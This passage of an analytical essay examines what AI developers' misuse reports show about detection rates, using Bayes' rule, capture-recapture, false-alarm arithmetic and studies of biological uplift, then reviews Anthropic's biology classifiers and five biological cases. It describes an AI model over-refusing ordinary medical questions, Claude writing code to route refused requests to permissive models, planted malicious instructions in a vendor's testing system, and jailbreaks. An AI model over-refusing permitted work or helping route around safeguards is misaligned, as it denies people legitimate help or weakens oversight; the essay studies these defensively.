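The count is much weaker evidence of careless-only detection if the reader still knows that there were 900 careless operations but considers every number of careful ones from zero to 100 equally likely. Equal detection could then also explain the count, provided there were hardly any careful operations to catch. The likelihood ratio falls from a hundred million to about five, so a reader who began with even odds would end up about 84 per cent confident in careless-only detection.

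Finally, suppose the reader does not know the number of careless operations either, and thinks it could be anything from 500 to 1,500. If careful and careless operations are equally likely to be caught, 720 catches would mean there were about 900 operations in total. If only careless operations are caught, 720 catches would mean there were about 900 careless operations, plus any number of careful ones. A count of 720 is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a reader who started with even odds should keep them.

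Readers of the actual reports are in this last position, or a worse one, because they don't know the 80 per cent figure either. After reading a total like "more than 40 networks", people who already trusted the developers and people who doubted them can both reasonably keep their views.

### Estimating what two developers both missed

Capture-recapture is a statistical method for estimating the size of a population that nobody can count in full. An ecologist nets some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back, then nets a second batch. If 40 per cent of the second batch carry marks, the first netting probably caught about 40 per cent of the fish in the lake. Public-health researchers do the same with overlapping lists of people, for example to estimate how many people in a country use heroin.

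Two AI developers' lists of misusers could in principle take the place of the two nettings. Suppose that developer A catches 40 operations and developer B catches 30, and that 12 operations appear on both lists. (These numbers are invented too.) Developer A caught 12 of B's 30, or 40 per cent. If B's catches are a fair sample of all operations, A caught about 40 per cent of the total, so the total is about 100. The general formula multiplies the two catches and divides by the overlap:

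40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two developers saw 58 different operations between them (40 plus 30, minus the 12 on both lists), which leaves 42 that neither saw. The method also gives the catch rates that the reports lack, 40 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B.

The calculation assumes that being on A's list does not make an operation more likely to be on B's, and that every operation is equally easy to catch. AI developers' lists would violate both assumptions.

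According to the Future of Life Institute, member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This sharing helps security but makes capture-recapture estimates less reliable.

Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied how such sharing affects estimates of drug use, where the police and probation services refer people to treatment. They call a person who has been passed from one list to another "precaptured". Counting that person as a recapture is like the ecologist keeping some marked fish from the first netting and tipping them into the second. Those fish don't help to estimate how many others are in the lake.

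In the invented example, suppose that six of the 12 shared operations are on B's list only because A told B about them. B then found 24 operations on its own, six of which were also on A's list. The estimate becomes 40 × 24 ÷ 6, or 160. The estimated number that neither developer saw rises from 42 to 102, so the original estimate missed more than half of the unseen operations. The Kenyan campaign, which Anthropic found after a warning from OpenAI, is a real case of precapture.

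Lists can depend on each other without a formal agreement. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes how this can happen with records of workplace deaths in Norway. When the police and the labour inspectorate learn of a death, the doctor who examines the body probably hears that it was work-related and records it as such. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimate of unrecorded deaths is too low.

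Operations that neither developer can detect are a more serious problem. If there were another 50 of these, the counts of 40, 30 and 12 would not change, so the formula would still give 100 although the true total would be 150.

The error is large even if careful operations have some chance of being on a list. In the earlier example of 900 careless and 100 careful operations, suppose a second developer has the same catch rates and works independently. Each developer catches 725 operations, and about 576 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 912, close to the number of careless operations alone, which implies that about 38 operations escaped both developers. The real number is about 126, of which about 90 are careful. The formula's estimate is close to the number of careless operations that escaped, about 36, and leaves out nearly all of the careful ones.

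Earlier studies found that nobody can reliably estimate a total population when some members are harder to capture than others. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) therefore proposes estimating only the number of individuals whose chance of capture exceeds some threshold, and tests this approach on simulated data and on snowshoe hares. An equivalent estimate for AI misuse would cover only the operations that developers had a reasonable chance of catching, and would leave out the people of most concern.

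The estimate can also be too high if many misusers keep to one company's models, because the overlap between lists will then be small for reasons unrelated to how many escaped. Someone who uses only Claude, for example, cannot appear on OpenAI's list, however good OpenAI's detection is. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that treating everyone as equally easy to capture may bias an estimate "in arbitrary ways". So although tips and uncatchable actors each make the estimate too low, we could not assume that an estimate from real data was a minimum.

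More data does not necessarily help, as Jones and colleagues found when estimating how many people in England used heroin or crack cocaine in 2009–10. Their three lists, of people in treatment, arrested for possession or on probation, covered 192,551 individuals. Four statistical models fitted the lists perfectly but gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing among such models picked the highest, which would have meant that 2.7 per cent of working-age adults used these drugs. Experts thought that infeasible. Adding a fourth list, of prisoners, raised the best-fitting estimate to 1,614,000.

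Jones and colleagues also invented two datasets, each with a true total of 200,000, to see how far off the standard method was. It gave about 174,000 for one and 307,000 for the other. They point out that the absolute error is largest when the lists cover only a small share of the population, which may well be true of careful misusers.

The choice between models also leaves room for wishful thinking. *Estimating the prevalence of problem drug use from drug-related mortality data* criticises published estimates based on more than 150 separate analyses, which the investigators refitted in different ways until the results seemed credible. A company estimating its own catch rate could do the same and would have a stronger motive.

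*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) argues that every estimate of the size of a partly observed population depends on an assumption about the people nobody saw, and that researchers cannot test this assumption with their data. It concludes that if they cannot find a suitable assumption, they should not produce an estimate.

That is the right advice for the published misuse reports. The English researchers could at least match individuals across lists, whereas OpenAI counts networks and Anthropic usually counts accounts or operations. The two companies also cover different periods, and both publish only a selection of their cases. Few overlaps between those cases are known, and at least one came from a tip.

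### Finding no hacking on the strongest models

The difficulty is greater when the number of catches is zero. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Anthropic also says that none of the report's cases, apart from one of distillation, involved those models. This second statement is weaker than saying it found no malicious cyber activity, because it could be true even if Anthropic had found other misuse and left it out of the report.

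The reassuring explanation is that the safeguards worked. Guru and colleagues describe filters on the most capable models that block requests in real time, such as requests to write ransomware or steal data in bulk. Security professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attack can apply to a verification programme. A hacker who runs into these filters may give up. Zhipu's failure to copy Fable's hacking abilities suggests that the filters have an effect.

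But if hackers switched to less well guarded models, as Zhipu's employees did, Anthropic's finding shows that the safeguards moved the misuse elsewhere rather than preventing it. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that the operators of the unauthorised platform for life scientists set it up to send any request Claude refused automatically to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic would see the refused request but not what happened to it next.

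Hackers may also not have needed a stronger model. In Anthropic's report, hackers stole data from airlines and governments using weaker models and familiar methods. A hacker who can already get into a company's systems within hours has little reason to risk losing an account on a stronger model with stricter filters.

Restricted access may explain part of the result, particularly for Mythos, because a model with fewer users should have fewer people misusing it. Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic was still studying the hacking abilities of its most capable model before making it widely available.

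Lack of interest is a less convincing explanation. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial companies. He planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system and obtained the vendor's keys to several companies' models. Over about four days, he tried similar attacks on roughly 30 AI companies. His stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and he tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed, according to Anthropic. Other criminals may also have wanted a stronger model.

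Detection often takes months, so an operation that began on one of the newer models in the summer might still have been undetected when Anthropic published the report on 10 September.

The most worrying explanation is that someone misused these models and Anthropic did not notice, perhaps because they used a stolen key or divided up the work.

Anthropic seems to recognise this weakness. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name, describes a move towards keeping data from the most capable models for 30 days, so that investigators can detect hacking campaigns spread over many requests. A finding of no misuse will be stronger evidence after that change, because investigators will have more data to search.

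The invented catch rates illustrate how strong the finding is as evidence. If ten careless operations had used Fable for hacking, and Anthropic had an 80 per cent chance of catching each, the probability of missing all ten would be about one in ten million. With ten careful operations and a 5 per cent chance of catching each, it would be about 60 per cent. At that catch rate, there would have to be 59 careful operations before the probability of missing them all fell below 5 per cent.

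Anthropic's statement is therefore good evidence that there was no wave of noisy hacking on its strongest models. This matters because most of the hacking in its earlier reports was noisy. But the statement provides very little evidence about whether a few careful people used those models for hacking.

### What catching a skilled actor adds

Optimists can reply that they never meant to rely on the count. They argue that catching trained spies, as developers have done, is much better evidence than catching any number of scams.

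Bayes' rule shows why they are right. Suppose a developer catches either 80 per cent or 5 per cent of careful operations, and everyone agrees that it catches 80 per cent of scams. Catching a scam is then equally probable under either rate, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the combined ratio for a hundred scams is still 1. But if a careful operation is known to have taken place and the developer caught it, the ratio is 80 to 5, or 16 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. One such catch would also refute the claim that developers never catch careful people.

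However, the ratio of 16 applies only to a single known attempt. If ten careful operations took place, a developer with a 5 per cent catch rate would have a 40 per cent chance of catching at least one, and the ratio would fall to about 2.5. If 100 took place, that developer would almost certainly catch at least one, so a catch would barely distinguish a poor defence from a good one. Not knowing the number of attempts weakens this argument too, though much less than it weakens an argument from total catches.

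It also matters whether the skilled actor was careful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected suspicious activity by GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, in mid-September 2025. This is strong evidence that Anthropic can catch professionals who run long, automated campaigns through its model, but weaker evidence that it can catch those who ask the model for very little.

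Technically skilled criminals are often careless. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, a French speaker who called himself "frkoo", downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that the developers had left inside. This was impressive engineering, but he also exposed his own server's address and the credentials for several of his Telegram bots. He sold stolen card details from a website with an address that imitated the French national police's. His case shows that Anthropic can catch a technically able criminal, but he had done little to make that difficult.

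Catches should count most when the people caught had tried to hide from the AI developer in particular. The Yemeni rocket cell and the ScopeCreep malware's creator, who used single-use ChatGPT accounts, are good examples. A dozen cases like these would support the optimistic reading better than a thousand more cases of romance scams.

A rising share of such cases would be more informative still. In the invented example, careful operations make up five of the 725 catches, or 0.7 per cent. If the developer improved its catch rate for them from 5 to 40 per cent, it would catch 40, and their share would rise to 5.3 per cent. Total catches would grow by less than 5 per cent, to 760, so the improvement would be much easier to see in the share than in the total.

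The same rise could occur without any improvement. If the number of careful operations grew from 100 to 800 while the catch rate stayed at 5 per cent, the developer would again catch 40, but the number that escaped would grow from 95 to 760. Someone who saw only the number of catches could not tell whether the developer had become better at catching operations or far more were escaping.

The same doubt applies to real trends, including the rising share of higher-risk accounts that Guru and colleagues found. Anthropic's September report also describes influence operators taking more trouble to hide. They had Claude remove the usual signs of automated writing, made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and stripped metadata and codenames from documents before delivery. This could mean that Anthropic is getting better at catching careful misusers, or that misusers in general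 are becoming more careful, in which case more of them are probably getting away.

Time to detection could help distinguish better detection from an increase in the number of careful operations. If detection were improving, developers should find these operations sooner after they begin, but an increase in number alone would not have that effect. However, the reports rarely give an operation's start date.

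## What changes when attempts are rare and one miss is enough

A developer that stops four out of five scam rings has done useful work, and society can absorb the harm from the fifth. The same catch rate would be far less reassuring if it applied to people trying to cause mass deaths, because missing even one could be a disaster. Such people are also very rare, which makes them hard to pick out from everyone else. The arithmetic below shows how much harder this makes the developer's job. Its inputs are invented except where a source is named.

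### False alarms

Suppose a model has a billion accounts and ten belong to people planning mass murder. An extraordinarily good automated detector might find 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flag only 0.01 per cent of everyone else. It would probably flag all ten planners, along with about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged account in 10,000 would belong to a planner.

People who expect most of the flags to be right are committing the base-rate fallacy, because they judge a flag by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare planners are. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are what limits systems for detecting computer break-ins for the same reason, and they are the limit here too. Raising the share of planners the detector catches from 99 to 100 per cent would find, on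 average, 0.1 more planners, whereas cutting the share of innocent people it flags by a factor of ten would spare 90,000 of them. For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 100 million.

The same detector would work very well against a common crime such as credit card fraud. Schneier (2005) noted in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* that Americans had 900 million credit cards and that thieves used about 1 per cent of them each year. The invented detector would flag about 8.9 million stolen cards and 89,000 good ones, so 99 per cent of its flags would be right. A false alarm would also require little more than a phone call to the cardholder.

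Schneier, a security technologist, was criticising American plans to find terrorists by searching everyone's emails, phone calls and purchases. He assumed a trillion such events a year, ten real plots and a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent events. Such a detector would raise a billion false alarms for every plot it found.

An AI developer has better evidence, because it can often read what a user is asking for. Dangerous requests may also be easier to define than terrorist plots in general, which Schneier thought had no clear profile. But legitimate researchers ask many of the same questions, and someone planning an attack can word requests like theirs.

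### Reviewing flags in stages

Kim Taipale, who ran a research organisation on technology and national security, gave the standard reply to this argument in his testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007). He accepted that when a detector looks for something extremely rare, most of its alarms will be false, even if it is very accurate. But he objected that nobody sensible would act on a single automated flag. Real systems screen in stages, and only the people flagged at one stage go on to the slower, more accurate checks at the next.

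OpenAI screens for possible violence this way. Only a limited number of flagged cases reach the last stage, an in-depth investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk.

Two stages of human review would greatly change the invented example. Suppose each stage clears 99 per cent of the innocent people and 10 per cent of the planners who reach it.

| Stage | Planners still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
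|---|---|---|---|
| Automated detector | 9.9 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| First human review | 8.9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| In-depth investigation | 8.0 | 10 | 44% |

The developer ends up with a list of about 18 suspects, nearly half of them genuine, which the police could use. The work is also affordable. If a first review takes 15 minutes, 100,000 reviews would keep about 14 people busy for a year.

The main drawbacks are lost privacy and missed planners. Strangers would read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people, and investigators would look closely at 1,000 of them. The detector found 99 per cent of planners, but the whole process catches only 80 per cent, because reviewers can dismiss a real one at each stage. Tumbler Ridge was a failure of this kind.

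Taipale thought that investigators could find many of the people they had wrongly cleared by following links from confirmed suspects to their associates. He cited early research in which this method left almost no terrorists undetected, though he conceded that real systems needed more study. It is a good method against a group. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006), the paper Taipale was answering, also stressed how closely the September 11 attackers were connected. But if a reviewer wrongly clears someone working alone, there may be no associate whose case leads back to him.

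Human reviewers also disagree about what they read. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a meeting at which OpenAI staff discussed about ten cases to decide when to contact the police. One case involved a Texas teenager who had spent hours role-playing a shooting at his school and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of the building. Some employees wanted to report him, but the company's leaders decided against it. He has committed no violence that employees know of, but that doesn't show who was right. Reviewers looking for people planning mass murder would face similar cases and never learn whether most of their decisions were correct.

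According to the same account, OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, which is the baseline Rijo found missing. If the leaked figure is right, the more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 put the annual rate at roughly 27 to 53 times its earlier level. OpenAI would then be contacting the police far more readily than before, but nobody outside the company knows what share of the new referrals were justified. OpenAI had earlier defended its caution by pointing to the distress an unannounced police visit causes a young person and their family.

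Developers can reduce the harm from false alarms by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Taipale wanted automated flags to lead only to further investigation, never directly to serious consequences. Refusing to answer one question is much milder than a ban or a police visit, so a developer can accept more mistaken refusals.

Refusals also do harm when there are enough of them. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused ordinary medical questions, including exam questions on anatomy and textbook descriptions of inherited metabolic diseases. The researchers could not establish whether Anthropic's biology classifier was responsible. If it was, a safeguard aimed at other people was blocking material well outside its stated scope and denying doctors and students ordinary medical information.

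### How high the catch rate would have to be

Suppose that 20 people make capable attempts, meaning attempts that would succeed unless somebody stopped them. If a defence catches each attempt with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all 20 is p²⁰.

| Catch rate per attempt | Average number missed | Chance of stopping all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
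| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.74% | 0.05 | 95% |

A defence that catches 80 per cent of attempts, as the staged review did, would almost certainly miss at least one of the 20. A 95 per cent chance of stopping all 20 requires a catch rate of about 99.7 per cent, or no more than about one miss in 390 attempts.

A defence that falls short of this is still worth having. Catching 80 per cent would prevent 16 of the 20 catastrophes on average, and few other measures could save as many lives. The table shows only that such a defence would not be enough on its own.

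The required rate also depends heavily on the number of attempts. It is 99 per cent for five capable attempts and 95 per cent for one. It is also lower if many attempts would fail anyway. If nine in ten of the people who escape detection would fail, a catch rate of 97.4 per cent would be enough for 20 attempts, and a rate of 80 per cent would give a 67 per cent chance of avoiding any catastrophe. How good a developer's detection has to be therefore depends partly on things it does not control, such as how difficult the attack is.

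### How much evidence it would take

Showing that a defence meets such a standard is harder than stating the standard. Suppose a developer has faced n capable attempts and stopped every one. Its true miss rate, m, could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. The usual approach is to find the miss rate at which a perfect record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

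When m is small, the solution is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A higher miss rate would make the perfect record even less likely, so 3 ÷ n is a 95 per cent upper bound.

A developer would need to stop about 300 attempts in a row to show a miss rate below 1 per cent, and nearly 1,200 to show the rate of about 0.26 per cent needed in the previous calculation. At 20 attempts a year, reaching the higher number would take 58 years, during which both the models and the attackers would have changed greatly.

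A perfect record against 20 attempts is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a miss rate of up to 14 per cent (the rule of three, which is slightly inaccurate for small samples, gives 15). A developer with a 14 per cent miss rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of stopping all of the next 20.

The attempts also have to be of the right kind. A thousand banned scammers would not count towards the 300, because catching one kind of attacker reveals little about catching another, as in the earlier two-group example. Real attempts are also hard to count. If someone escaped detection and then killed thousands of people, investigators would probably discover that he had used a model, but if he failed in his garage, nobody might ever know, and the developer would wrongly think it had missed no one.

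### Several chances to catch one plot

The strongest objection to these calculations is that they treat an attempt as one event that a developer either catches or misses. A real plot takes months. The planner has to learn what to do, obtain materials, prepare them and carry out the attack. He can make a mistake at every stage, so a defence that is unlikely to stop him at any one stage may still be likely to stop him overall.

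Suppose defenders have four independent chances to detect a plot, each with a 30 per cent probability of success. The planner escapes all four with probability 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, so the defenders detect the plot 76 per cent of the time. Eight chances would raise this to 94 per cent, and 17 to more than 99.7 per cent.

Taipale made a version of this argument about terrorism. Jonas and Harper had objected that terrorist attacks are too rare to provide the examples needed to train a valid predictive model. Taipale answered that a system could look for the more common activities that come before an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers, acquiring weapons and watching a target. Combining separate detectors for these activities would allow better inferences about the attack than using any one of them alone.

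He also argued that avoiding detection creates new evidence. When British forces in Northern Ireland set up a roadblock, they often watched the side roads for drivers who turned off to avoid it. AI developers have used the same idea with some success. Anthropic, for example, banned the two toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions. A planner who hides his location, changes accounts and splits up his questions may attract attention that he would have avoided by doing none of these things.

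This argument is persuasive when applied to people who hide clumsily, but the 76 per cent figure assumes that the four chances are independent. They would not be if the same habits protected a planner every time. Someone who uses one ordinary account in a supported country, asks little and never mentions his purpose has no need to evade checks, because nothing in his account details, requests or pattern of use looks suspicious.

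Suppose half of planners are careless and each check catches 55 per cent of them, while the other half are careful and each check catches only 5 per cent. A single check still catches 30 per cent of planners overall. Four checks would catch 96 per cent of the careless planners but only 19 per cent of the careful ones, or 57 per cent overall. If every planner had the same 30 per cent chance of being caught at each check, four checks would catch 76 per cent. In the extreme case, every check catches the same 30 per cent of planners, so extra checks add nothing.

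| Number of checks | Independent checks | Half careless, half careful | The same people pass every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 57% | 30% |
| 8 | 94% | 67% | 30% |
| 17 | 99.8% | 79% | 30% |

Seventeen checks catch almost all planners in the second column but miss a fifth of them in the third. A developer that tested each check separately would measure 30 per cent every time in both cases, so it could not tell which column described its checks.

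Checks are more likely to be independent if they rely on different kinds of evidence. A second classifier that reads the same messages may well make the same mistakes as the first. A supplier who questions an odd order, or a relative who notices what is in the garage, has evidence that doesn't depend on what the planner typed. The argument from repeated chances therefore supports confidence in society's defences as a whole more than in any one developer's.

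### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

Nobody is publicly known to have used an AI model to cause deaths on a catastrophic scale. Perhaps nobody has seriously tried, people have tried and failed for lack of skill, materials or persistence, or safeguards have stopped them. Only the last explanation would be evidence that the defences work, but the explanations can overlap because safeguards may also deter people from trying.

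The historical record suggests that attempts were rare well before chatbots existed. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 analysis that found 42 incidents of biological terrorism between 1972 and 2014, or about one a year, and 24 other crimes with biological agents between 1990 and 2015. Many of these were hoaxes or threats, or caused no casualties. The only one of the 42 terrorist incidents to kill anyone was the 2001 anthrax mailings in the United States, which killed five people.

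Other counts differ. *From pandemics to preparedness* records 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* records 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020, about six times as many a year, and 434 involving chemical agents. The counts presumably differ in what they include, but even the highest biological count averages only about four events a year worldwide.

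The number of attempts also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* found 353 incidents, which peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five a year by 2020–2021, before ChatGPT existed. A few years with few incidents since then could have happened without AI safeguards.

A quiet period reveals little about defences if capable attempts are rare. Suppose that people with a chatbot's help make one capable attempt every ten years on average, at random times. The chance of four years without a catastrophe would be 67 per cent with no defences and 100 per cent with perfect ones. By Bayes' rule, four quiet years therefore favour perfect defences over none by only 1.5 to one. If capable attempts came once a year on average, the chance without defences would be only 2 per cent, and the ratio would be about 55 to one. The historical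 record makes the lower rate more believable, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that safeguards work.

But rarity also helps the developers. If only one capable attempt occurs in ten years, a defence that catches 80 per cent of attempts has an 80 per cent chance of getting through the decade without a miss. The much worse odds for 20 attempts apply only if there are that many, so it matters a great deal whether AI is making more people capable of an attempt.

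*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of this for biology. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the steps for making a virus.

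The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so this measure showed no sign that the models had helped.

Other measures suggested that AI might have helped. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. A statistical model fitted after the trial, which pooled all the tasks, estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

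The trial was too small to rule out an important effect, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents, and a beginner could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. Both findings support the idea that a novice who tried something similar in 2025 would probably have failed whatever the developer did.

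The trial did not test whether safeguards work, because the models ran with their safety classifiers switched off. It also made a real attempt look easier by leaving out the need to obtain materials and set up a laboratory. But it may understate the danger in other ways. The participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image for help. The models are also now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

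*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested planning instead of laboratory work. People with a little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used an AI model that was being evaluated before release, while others had only a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tools each writer had used. The experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological plans.

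Both studies suggest that the models they tested gave novices limited help with biology. Neither covers trained scientists, who could recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions. There are fewer of them, but they are the most likely to turn modest help into a capable attempt, and they could most easily pass for legitimate researchers.

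## Biological misuse: reported cases and the safeguards that block requests

Trained scientists are also the users whom biological safeguards handle worst. A developer has to find an account and gather evidence before banning it, but these safeguards rely on a safety classifier, which needs only the message. The classifier can block the first question from a new account without anyone knowing who sent it, and block the same question again if the sender returns under another name.

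The drawback is that a classifier bases its decision almost entirely on the text of a request. Much biological research is dual use, meaning it can help or harm people. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. Two researchers with opposite purposes could send Claude the same request, and the classifier would treat them alike.

### How Anthropic blocks requests

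Anthropic's classifiers are small AI models that run alongside Claude. The company writes rules, which it calls a constitution, for what to block and what to allow. It then trains the classifiers on examples it creates from those rules.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a version that works in two stages. The first stage uses little computation and screens every exchange by checking Claude's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. Anything suspicious goes to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1 per cent.

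When a biology request to Fable 5 is blocked, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic is so cautious with this model because it can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, and because the company's tests suggest it could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find anywhere else.

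Anthropic wants Fable's classifier to block clearly harmful requests and dual-use ones. The classifier also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very probably harmless but close to those categories. At launch the margin was so wide that Fable refused almost all biology requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these refusals became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

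In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules, asked experts to comment on them and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks dropped by about 85 per cent. The change mainly helped people asking about their health or studies, and doctors doing clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research.

Other safeguards supplement the classifier. Staff can investigate a blocked request and ban the accounts behind it. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in 2025 that Anthropic also removes users who persistently try to jailbreak Claude (trick it into answering questions it should refuse). Anthropic pays outsiders to report "universal" jailbreaks, which get past all of a model's safeguards at once. One researcher had earned $25,000 for finding one, and Anthropic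 had fixed the flaw.

The last layer is a trusted access programme, which opens restricted capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model released in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has the stricter safeguards, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos.

OpenAI's process for violent users is partly similar, with automated flags followed by human review and then bans. In biology, Anthropic says other AI companies have taken "analogous steps" in releasing their most advanced capabilities, but it does not describe those steps.

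### The five cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five biological cases. The company believes it is the first private firm to publish evidence that its platform may have been misused to develop biological weapons. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly because identifying the people involved could put them at risk. Those people were all working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm or take the cases as a sign that a Claude-assisted biological threat is imminent.

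Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said nobody announces in "a comic book kind of way" that they want to build a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). He said the company did not know whether the research in the first case was meant for a weapon. So the evidence of wrongdoing is much weaker here than in the hacking cases, where Anthropic could identify victims.

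| Research | Model | What the classifier did | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Not given | Blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped to edit research papers | The block itself |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Did not stop the work on these weak models | Not given |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Opus 5 | Let the work through | Not given, but the reseller shared connections with banned accounts |
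| Designing molecules based on venoms | Not given | Let most of the work through | Not given; banned for evading regional restrictions |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Not given | Let most of the work through | Not given; banned for evading regional restrictions |

The classifier did best in the first case, where it blocked every exchange connected with the grant application, which proposed making a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The case led Anthropic to the unauthorised platform for life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' location, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected.

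The platform was back within days, and within weeks its developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code for sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, after the developers described the task as a way to fix excessive refusals.

The research on the virus continued, and Claude helped edit papers that emphasised what the modified virus had lost rather than what it had gained. The classifier had reliably blocked one dangerous request, but it did not stop the project or keep Claude out of it entirely.

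In the second case, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude. The researcher's laboratory group probably had samples of the virus. Related strains have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person.

All of these exchanges took place on models from Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic says this was because its classifiers block such work on stronger models. This explanation is plausible, and similar to what happened when Zhipu gave up on Fable. But Anthropic does not report any blocked attempts on a stronger model, so the researcher may have used a weak one for other reasons, such as its price. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with study design and data analysis, and much less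 uplift than a stronger model would have.

In the third case, a reseller's customer used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft an entire grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plans, for a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live viruses. The project would identify genes that help these viruses disable the immune system, and show that removing one of them weakens the virus. The classifier did not block the work because the stated aim was a weaker virus. Anthropic points out that the findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the same function.

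This case also shows a limit of Fable's safeguards. If the customer had asked Fable, its classifier would probably have sent the request to Opus 5, the same model that wrote the application. A fallback withholds the strongest model's additional abilities, but the user still has access to those of the next model.

The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to compile an atlas of venom components and then build software for designing new molecules from them. The stated goal was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs, but the atlas also covered substances that act on targets involved in paralysis.

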